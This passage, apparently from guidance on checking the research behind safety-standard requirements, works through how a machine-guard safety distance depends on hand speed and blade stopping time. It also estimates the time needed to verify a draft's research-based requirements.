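The calculation is right, but up to 5 in 100 participants reached faster than 1.8 metres per second. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 450 mm in 0.225 seconds and arrives 0.025 seconds before the blade stops. The committee can either correct the note or choose a speed that covers more people. It should also ask where the 0.25-second stopping time came from. If that was the figure for a new machine and a worn brake takes 0.3 seconds, the distance should be 540 mm.

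Someone who knows the work has to answer the last question. Operators stand and may lean forward as they reach, which could make their hands move faster than those of seated students. The committee could look for a study of operators, have someone measure operators' hand speed, or add a safety margin and state that it is a judgement. If a model summarised the study, the checker can also run the altered-source test to see whether the summary came from the paper or from the model's memory.

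The committee should ask these questions about every requirement based on research. It could check only a random sample of the background references, though a sample of ten can easily miss a few false ones.

None of the studies described here timed this check. The closest figures are for clinicians who already had the studies and spent about 10 minutes on each MedEvidence question, and for checking answers to contextual questions, which took 10 to 60 minutes each. At those rates, checking a draft with 30 research-based requirements would take 5 to 30 hours.

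All four questions start from the study that the committee cites, so they can't reveal a study that the committee left out. If another study had measured operators and found a speed of 2.3 metres per second, the distance would have to be 575 mm. Somebody has to repeat the search to find such a study.
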